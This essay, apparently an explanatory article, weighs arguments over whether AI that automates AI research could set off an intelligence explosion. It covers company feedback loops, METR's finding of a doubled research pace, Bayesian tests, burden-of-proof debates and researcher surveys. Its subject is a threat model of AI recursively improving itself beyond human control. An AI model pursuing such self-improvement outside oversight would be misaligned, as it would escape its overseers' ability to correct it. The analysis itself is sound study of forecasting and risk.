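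This is decent evidence against the idea that intelligence always runs into sharply diminishing returns just above the level of an ape. It is much weaker evidence for a feedback loop, because early humans did not redesign their own brains, and the natural selection that improved them did not become more intelligent as it did so. Yudkowsky's case for an explosion assumes that a mind that can improve itself will climb the same curve of returns faster and faster. That requires the curve for engineers to resemble the one for evolution, and he considers it almost certain that the two differ.

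There are two more reasons for caution. Much of humans' advantage over chimpanzees may come from passing knowledge on through language, a threshold that a species can cross only once. Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed it, since they still can't transfer a complete skill from one brain to another. A selection effect may also make intelligence look easier to evolve than it usually is, because only species that evolved it can study their own past.

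### Companies that improve their own tools

In 2010 Naam made a similar argument about companies, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam described companies such as Intel as superhuman intelligences made up of people, computers and software. Intel's faster chips run better simulations and more powerful design programs, which help its engineers create the next chips. This direct feedback loop did not lead to runaway growth at Intel. At Google, percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers had slowed over time.

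Naam concluded only that self-improvement does not always lead to runaway growth, and one counterexample is enough to establish that. The objection depends on the much stronger claim that self-improvement never leads to runaway growth. Intel is poor evidence for that claim because its faster chips did not create more chip designers.

Revenue is also the wrong thing to measure. A company's sales slow when most of its potential customers have already bought the product, even if the product keeps improving just as fast. Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years during the period when Naam saw growth slowing at large technology companies.

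Intel's history gives the skeptics some support on another point. According to Yudkowsky, Intel spent around 17 percent of its sales on research, so doubling its research staff would have been expensive but possible. It never did this to get new chips twice as fast, which suggests that many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. A company with unlimited AI engineers would face the same problem.

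Vinding adds that even the largest company depends on the rest of the economy for nearly everything it uses. If a million times as many agents suddenly began writing software, the supply of hardware and energy would soon limit them. The question is then whether the whole economy can explode. Vinding acknowledges that the growth rate of the world economy has risen sharply in the past, but thinks recent trends give some reason to doubt that it will do so again.

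### AI that already helps to build AI

The laboratory version is the most relevant to current AI, because the system making the improvements is the same kind as the one being improved. Naam wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to improve itself, but that he saw no runaway acceleration. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies. He did not claim that an explosion was impossible, and said that breakthroughs could change the situation.

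METR's finding in November that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled weakens Naam's evidence against an explosion. But he can reply that this doubling is not an explosion, since a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan had already warned against jumping from one to the other. He lists six things people tend to confuse: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating a whole process, faster progress, recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion. Evidence for one is not enough to establish the next. METR's result is good evidence of faster progress at one company, but it leaves open the question of an intelligence explosion.

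Narayanan's main example is software engineering. On many teams, AI now writes nearly all the code. These teams release new versions somewhat faster, but it is unclear whether users are better off, and the companies still need engineers. Narayanan expects AI research to go the same way, with AI doing every task that someone can specify and people doing the work in between, which is hard to describe but still essential. If so, people will always be a bottleneck. But this is a prediction, and AI has taken over many kinds of work that once seemed too vague to hand to a machine.

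Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, raises two further doubts about METR's result. Growth in the computing power available for experiments probably caused some of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, which is a different use. The result also concerns only the automation of AI research, and an AI that surpasses every AI researcher might still lack the data to surpass experts in other fields.

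Tom Davidson, whose earlier work with Eth favored an explosion after full automation, takes the result as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). Extra AI labor has roughly doubled the pace without running into a shortage of compute, which rules out the most severe bottlenecks that some economists expected. A shortage could develop later, and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Davidson still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

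### A test with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much the absence of an explosion should change someone's mind. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of no explosion so far if explosions are possible) / (chance of no explosion so far if they are impossible)

The denominator of the fraction is 1, because if explosions are impossible, none can have happened. Only the numerator is open to dispute, and it depends on when the theory predicts an explosion.

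The objection works very well against the theory that any group using its inventions to get better at inventing will have an intelligence explosion within a few centuries. Civilization has met this condition for a long time, so suppose the theory gives only a 10 percent chance that no explosion would have happened by now. Someone who initially gave the theory a 50 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 1, would multiply those odds by 0.1. The new odds are 0.1 to 1, or a probability of about 9 percent.

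Another theory is that no explosion happens until AI does nearly all AI research. In August 2026 AI did about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level supervision. The highest level of automation on the company's chart was still at zero, as Narayanan notes. If this theory is true, the chance that an explosion would have happened already is therefore tiny, say 2 percent. The absence of an explosion is then almost no evidence against the theory, lowering its odds from 1 to 0.98 and its probability from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

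The table adds a theory between these two and a more skeptical starting point. All the percentages are illustrative.

| Theory | Chance of an explosion by now, if the theory is true | Belief that began at 50% | Belief that began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any group that improves its own tools runs away | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| AI that does a large part of the research is enough | 30% | 41% | 7% |
| AI must do nearly all of the research | 2% | 49.5% | 9.8% |

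Chollet might answer that he has many examples, not just one. Suppose each of 30 self-improving companies, empires and sciences had a 10 percent chance of runaway improvement. The chance of seeing it in none of them is then 0.9^30, or about 4 percent, so its absence would be strong evidence against the theory.

But this calculation assumes that the 30 cases are independent. If they all failed because human brains can't be copied or redesigned, they provide little more evidence about machines than a single case would, and a thirty-first company would add nothing.

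The same method works for METR's finding. Suppose a doubling of pace is twice as likely if an explosion is possible as it is otherwise. Someone who gives the late theory a 49.5 percent chance should then raise that to about 66 percent. If the doubling is only 1.2 times as likely, they should raise it to 54 percent. The smaller change makes more sense to people who think that a weak feedback loop, more hiring or more experimental compute could easily have doubled the pace.

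### Curves that look ordinary until late

Another reply is that an explosion might have begun without anyone noticing. Suppose a quantity follows the simple growth equation with an exponent of 2 and is due to reach infinity in 20 years. It only doubles in the first 10 years, then reaches ten times its starting level after 18 years and a hundred times after 19.8 years. Anyone who looked only at the level would see little unusual for most of that time.

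The growth rate gives more warning. In this example it rises in proportion to the quantity, so it too has doubled after ten years, and careful measurement would detect that. A milder acceleration is easier to miss, because with an exponent of 1.1 the growth rate rises by only 23 percent while the quantity grows eightfold. METR's overall estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times, which is much too wide to reveal a change of that size.

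So a lack of visible acceleration is equally compatible with the early stages of an explosion and with there never being one. People who expect an explosion can use this point to answer the objection, but it is not evidence that one will happen.

### Moving the threshold

Skeptics can fairly object that the theory can never be proven wrong if advocates move the threshold later each time no explosion occurs. If tool use doesn't set off an explosion, advocates can say that it takes computers. If computers don't, they can say that it takes AI, then AI that does half the research, then AI that does all of it.

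Yudkowsky's 2013 paper is open to this complaint. It predicts a "bottleneck or breakthrough" pattern, in which a self-improving mind either gets stuck without outside help or improves rapidly, with few cases in between. Yudkowsky noted that at least the bottleneck half of the prediction seemed to be coming true. But the theory fits both outcomes, so the many failures before a breakthrough can't count against it.

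Under Bayes' rule, people can favor later thresholds after AI passes earlier ones without an explosion, but they must also lower their overall probability that an explosion is possible. Suppose someone starts with that probability at 50 percent and divides it equally among ten thresholds, from 10 percent of AI research automated up to 100 percent. Each threshold gets 5 percent. If AI passes the first two without an explosion, 40 percentage points remain for an explosion against 50 for none, so the probability falls to 44 percent. If AI passes nine, it falls to 9 percent.

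People who named a late threshold in advance should lose much less confidence. If they had put 80 percent of their belief in an explosion on full automation, they would still be 44 percent confident in one after nine thresholds had passed without it. There is a strong case that Good was one of these people, because his argument began with a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. No such machine exists, so the absence of an explosion doesn't count against his argument. He was wrong, however, to expect the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

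Yudkowsky thinks Good's condition is far stricter than necessary, so an explosion could come sooner. AI progress without an explosion would therefore count more heavily against a theory like his. He also proposed that both sides make their predictions less vague by writing down growth curves for the returns to better thinking and saying which ones past events have ruled out.

A fair test of the late theory would be to watch AI research once machines do nearly all of it. If each doubling of software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips then took longer than the last over several generations of models, that would be strong evidence against the theory. If the doublings instead kept getting faster without more people or chips, skeptics could not dismiss each new acceleration as a one-time gain.

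Researchers seem willing to make such commitments. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 22 of them discussed milestones or evidence that would considerably change their views. They mentioned AI that completes 40-hour tasks, writes 10,000 lines of correct code or makes AI researchers ten times as productive. However, these milestones would mostly show that automation is near, not that progress would keep accelerating afterward.

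### Who has to prove what

Thorstad makes a more general case for skepticism that does not depend on civilization or companies having met the right conditions. Thorstad argues that the idea that AI will become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through sustained, accelerating growth is extraordinary, meaning implausible before we look at the specific evidence for it, and so needs extraordinary evidence. In Bayesian terms, someone who starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 needs evidence a thousand times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false just to reach even odds.

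Thorstad cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how strong the claim can be. In the model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad says that advocates of such growth have to give very good reasons to expect it, but he doesn't say that it is physically impossible.

Thorstad then gives four reasons to expect the opposite:

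- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in the United States yielded more than 40 approved drugs. By the 2000s it yielded less than one, after adjusting for inflation.
- **A single bottleneck is enough to slow the process.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm but not the rest, it can never run more than ten times as fast.
- **Growth runs into physical limits.** The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if too much power goes through them.
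- **Intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

Thorstad also supports the last point with a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modeling of oil reservoirs. In all five, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear improvement. Thorstad challenges advocates to name a plausible measure of intelligence that has risen exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had done so.

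METR's time horizon, introduced in 2025, is a reasonable candidate because it has doubled every few months. It only partly meets the challenge, since much of the growth came from more hardware and task length is not a direct measure of intelligence.

Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers has held up better. Chalmers argued that small differences in ability lead to large differences in what people can design. His example was Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. METR's doubling is also a single observation, so it can't show this either.

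Advocates can still question where Thorstad puts the burden of proof, because less specific claims are less extraordinary. The prediction of infinite intelligence in 18 months deserves a very low starting probability, but the prediction that progress will accelerate for a few years after researchers become easy to copy does not, especially since human population growth accelerated for far longer.

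Yudkowsky adds that people who deny an explosion are also making claims about the future that need defending, such as that improvements will soon run out or that millions of brilliant machines will accomplish little more than one. He admits that a theory with a longer defense seems to have more places where it could fail, but says the alternatives look simpler mainly because nobody has worked them out in as much detail.

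### What researchers expect

AI researchers mostly accept that AI could improve itself, but many doubt that the result would be explosive. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organizations. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Yet 16 expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints. Computing power was the most common constraint, mentioned in 11 interviews.

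Researchers at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen skeptical arguments repeatedly turn out to be false. Academics said their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a reputation. The companies are also prone to bias, because they attract believers and need to impress investors. The two groups may therefore disagree as much because of where they work as because of the evidence they have.

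The study has other limits. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of the 25 came through recommendations or professional contacts. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as exponential growth that eventually sustains itself without people, which is easier to achieve than growth at a rising percentage rate. The interviews took place before Anthropic's progress sped up.

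Some forecasts have since moved earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast mainly because AI improved so suddenly at mathematics. Smith quotes him on the progress from models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 to the Navier–Stokes proof.

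According to Tadepalli, forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. Tadepalli considers this unlikely and thinks people have changed their minds too quickly.

The researcher Ege Erdil is more skeptical, with a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

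Smith takes no side on whether an explosion will happen, and doubts the answer matters as much as people assume. In his introduction to Naam's September essay, he writes that AI is already superhuman in many respects and will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all of them. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" even if progress stays steady until then. By November, he increasingly doubted that AI safety discussions should center on a sudden explosion.

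If he is right, showing that explosions are impossible would not make advanced AI safe. It would mainly mean more time to prepare, perhaps a decade or more instead of a year or two.
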